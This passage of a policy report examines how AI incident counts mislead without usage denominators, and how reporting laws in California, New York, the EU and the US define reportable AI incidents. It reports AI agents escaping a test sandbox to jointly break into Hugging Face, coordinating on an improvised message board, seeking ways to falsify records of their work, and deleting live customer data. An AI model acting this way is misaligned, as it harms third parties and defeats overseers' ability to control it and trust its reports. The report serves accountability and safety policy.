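The researchers tried to separate these explanations for chatbots and self-harm. They considered conversations in which American users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them:

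1. They estimated the number of Americans who used chatbots each week, based on ChatGPT's user figures and its share of web traffic.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The researchers applied this figure to all chatbots.
3. They also applied OpenAI's data on undesirable answers to all chatbots. This gave a rate of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

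| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | Up sixfold |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | Tripled |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | Up by about 70% |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

On these estimates, each conversation had become safer, but total harm grew because many more people were using chatbots. Someone who saw only the database entries would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

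The totals in the table are probably too high, because OpenAI measured undesirable answers in especially challenging conversations. Other chatbots may also behave differently from ChatGPT, particularly the role-playing ones popular with teenagers. The researchers' model estimated a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% chance that the evidence was inconclusive.

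The method works less well for deliberate harm. The researchers could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not announce their attempts and most failures go unreported. Fraud is the critic's best example because it is the largest type of malicious use in recent incident data, but it is also one of the hardest harms to measure as a rate.

### Waymo's miles

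Data on how much a system is used is available for driverless cars, but not for most AI systems. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the distance its cars have driven without a human driver. The total was 271.3 million miles by June 2026.

Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had 3.77 on similar streets. Over all the miles Waymo's cars drove, that comes to about 180 crashes for Waymo and 1,020 for human drivers. A list of 180 injury crashes would look alarming to a reader who didn't know the distance.

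Comparing Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers requires care even with good data. About a third of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human figure upwards. It also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, found a similar but smaller advantage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, although the sample there was small.

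The institute's researchers first had to remove duplicates and trivial events from the official crash reports. Until 2025, for example, a company had to file a report if a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on would have been reported to the police.

Waymo was involved in 89 of those crashes, Cruise in 50 and Zoox in 10. These counts don't show which of the three companies has the most dangerous cars, because only Waymo discloses how many miles its cars drive. Nobody outside Cruise and Zoox can calculate their crash rates per mile.

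Developers of AI agents could publish similar figures. A useful denominator for database deletions would be the number of tasks in which an agent had permission to change live data. Railway, Replit and OpenAI could each count these tasks more easily than any outside researcher.

### What 48 months without a catastrophe can show

For some common harms, past incidents are a good predictor of those in the near future. For example, Charlotin's database of court cases involving invented citations kept growing at a steady pace for most of 2026.

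Past incident counts are much less useful for harms that depend on new abilities. For example, AI-assisted cyberattacks rose sharply only in the autumn of 2026, so a developer that set its testing priorities by the incident counts that August would have ranked them too low.

Counts are least useful for catastrophes that have never happened. No known AI incident has caused what OpenAI defines as severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so by the end of November 2026, 48 months had passed without such an event.

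Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the same every month, and call it *p*. The chance of getting through 48 months without one is (1 − *p*)⁴⁸. If *p* were 6%, that chance would be about 5%. A higher *p* would make 48 months without a catastrophe even less likely, so statisticians would say, with 95% confidence, that *p* is no more than about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of months is a quick way to get nearly the same answer (3 ÷ 48 = 6.25%).

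A monthly chance of 6% would make a catastrophe slightly more likely than not within a year. That figure is only an upper limit, and the real chance may be close to zero, but the clean record alone is not enough to tell whether it is. Ruling out a monthly chance of 1% would take 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe.

Waymo's data show the same problem on a small scale. Its cars had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area. Dividing 3 by 8.6 gives an upper limit of about 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have about a 15% chance of driving that far without such a crash. The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries comes from all its cities combined, where the rate is 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

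The calculation for AI also gives the clean record too much weight, because the systems changed during those 48 months. No AI model had completed the AISI's simulated attack on a small company network before April 2026. For a disaster that requires at least that level of hacking ability, only the eight months from April to November are relevant, and the upper limit rises to about 31% a month.

A critic can fairly object that this arithmetic applies to any disaster that hasn't happened, however absurd, so the reason to test for one has to come from other evidence. That evidence includes the AISI's results and the break-in at Hugging Face for large cyberattacks, and tests of how much a model helps people with laboratory work for biological weapons. Developers who want to keep testing for a catastrophe should have to produce such evidence, and drop a test if the threat behind it turns out implausible.

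### Prevented harm and small accidents

Incident counts leave out harms that were prevented. Anthropic's public model blocks certain biological tasks. If this stops someone from making a weapon, incident databases will have no record of it, just as if nobody had tried. The absence of incidents is therefore not a good reason to remove the safeguard.

Developers could help distinguish the two cases by publishing how many dangerous requests their safeguards blocked. These figures would need careful interpretation, because students and novelists also ask about dangerous subjects. Still, a few hundred serious attempts to get help with a weapon would be informative even if all of them failed.

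Small accidents can also be early signs of large ones, but only if the two share a cause. Another Railway customer had lost data in the same way shortly before PocketOS did, and OpenAI's agents were using an improvised message board weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. In both cases, fixing the weakness after the smaller event could have prevented the larger one.

The number of deepfake scams, whether it stays in the thousands or falls, is weak evidence of whether a model could help design a new pathogen, because the two harms require different abilities and different safeguards.

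### Choosing the tests that prevent the most harm

Expected harm depends partly on severity, which incident counts mostly leave out. Suppose one hazard kills 1,000 people every year, and another has one chance in 1,000 each year of killing a million. Both would kill an average of 1,000 people a year over the long run. But after 50 years, the first would have killed 50,000 people, while there is a 95% chance that the second would have killed nobody.

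Nobody can check the "one in 1,000" against experience, which weakens this reasoning. If the correct figure is one in a million, the expected toll is one death a year, and the testing budget would be better spent elsewhere. Testing in proportion to expected harm therefore depends on estimates that reasonable people dispute, and counting incidents cannot show who is right.

A model test also has to reduce the harm it targets, so a large expected harm is not enough to justify one. Suppose deepfake fraud causes 1,000 incidents a year, and better tests of mainstream models would prevent only 1% of them because most fraudsters use other tools. Suppose also that agents deleting data cause 50 incidents a year, and better tests would prevent half. The tests for data deletion would prevent 25 incidents a year and the tests for fraud 10, even though fraud is 20 times as common.

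The same reasoning weakens the critic's conclusion. A high incident count shows that somebody should act, but not necessarily a developer who can run a test. The Institute for Justice's long list of cases involving licence-plate readers is a strong argument for supervising police searches, but it gives little reason to change how anyone evaluates AI models.

### Who should check what model tests miss

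The people best placed to make a check are usually those who control the thing that can go wrong:

| What can go wrong | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| An agent's permissions and backups | The company that deploys the agent |
| A payment to a fraudster | The payer's own staff, or the bank |
| Misuse of a police database | An auditor from outside the department |
| The source of training data | The developer's lawyers, then a court or regulator |
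| A developer's handling of warnings | An independent investigator |

This division of work could leave developers with too little responsibility. A small car rental company has no expert on AI agents, and thousands of such companies would each have to learn the same lesson. When a supplier can protect every customer with one change, it should usually make that change. Railway's grace period for deletions and OpenAI's check on Codex's deletion commands are good examples of such changes.

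Developers have less control over a model that anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the original developer cannot easily observe what happens to such a model. They argue that incident reports should come from the whole chain of companies that adapt, supply and use AI.

Pesticides have a reporting system of this kind, which Wei and Heim say includes farm workers, doctors, hospitals, poison control centres and government agencies. A farm worker may not know which chemical caused a rash, and the chemical's manufacturer may never hear about it, so neither could compile the record alone.

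Independent investigators matter most when the failure is organisational, because managers may otherwise have to judge their own decisions. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their study therefore could not establish whether managers should have stopped the tests in June.

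### California's threshold for reporting

Laws on incident reporting will decide much of what future databases contain. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that leads to death or bodily injury
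- harm from a catastrophic risk, one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

In August 2026, a senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Judging by the definitions, this was probably because the attack injured nobody and its known damage was far below $1 billion.

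The clause on deception is harder to apply. Some of OpenAI's agents had looked for ways to falsify records of their work, but the state would also have had to find that this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The lack of injuries is the simpler explanation for why the law didn't cover the incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that exception applies only to the deception clause, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception.

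A spokesperson for the office defended the threshold, saying the law is "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A narrow reporting duty does spare officials from reading thousands of minor reports. But a threshold that excludes hundreds of agents jointly breaking into another company also excludes the kind of warning that could help prevent a worse attack.

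Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. After the attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

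The public may not learn about an incident even if it is reported. SB 53, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from public records requests. The state will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in January 2027. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

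### New York, the EU and the federal guidance

Other rules define a reportable event differently:

| Rules | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The four kinds of critical safety incident |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents |
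| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers only | Serious incidents |
| US federal guidance (voluntary) | Developers training or testing advanced agents | Control incidents and near misses |

New York's law identifies frontier models partly by the computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that computing power is a poor measure of the danger from agents, which depends more on their independence, their tools and where people use them. They also warn that the law gives some companies an incentive not to report incidents.

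The EU's rules for high-risk systems are the broadest, because companies that use a system must report incidents as well as those that supply it. But the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

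The American guidance, which three federal agencies published in October 2026, takes the broadest view of agents' behaviour. Hoefer explains that a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance excludes actions directed mainly by an attacker, for example through prompt injection. It covers only training and evaluation, so the loss of a customer's database would probably fall outside it.

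These definitions could reverse the critic's conclusion even if the underlying harm stayed the same. If researchers in 2030 counted only the reports made under the two state laws, almost every incident would involve a framework hazard, because the laws require reports of little else. Developers would then seem to have tested for the right things. The count would leave out the Arup fraud, the invented citations and the police searches. China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which Wei and Heim describe, require companies to report illegal content, so a count based on them would show yet another mix of incidents.

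### Encouraging companies to report

Incident reports can be used to prevent future incidents or to hold someone responsible for past ones, and these purposes often conflict. Wei and Heim found that few industries use one system for both, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting schemes for people such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers.

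AI companies face this conflict now. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face attack. The state can have good reasons to sue over an attack that its reporting law did not cover. But other companies may notice that OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures in August and was sued three months later.

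GovAI recommends trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. It also recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases. McGregor suggests governments begin with security incidents, because governments already have systems for collecting reports of software flaws and companies are less likely to resist.

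Extending the rules to tests would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It could also give officials more reports than they can handle, since companies were already investigating tens of thousands of events in September. To avoid this, the rules could require a full account of serious events and only a total for the rest.

An incident total would be much more useful alongside the number of tasks the agents had run. Federal rules on driverless cars require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.
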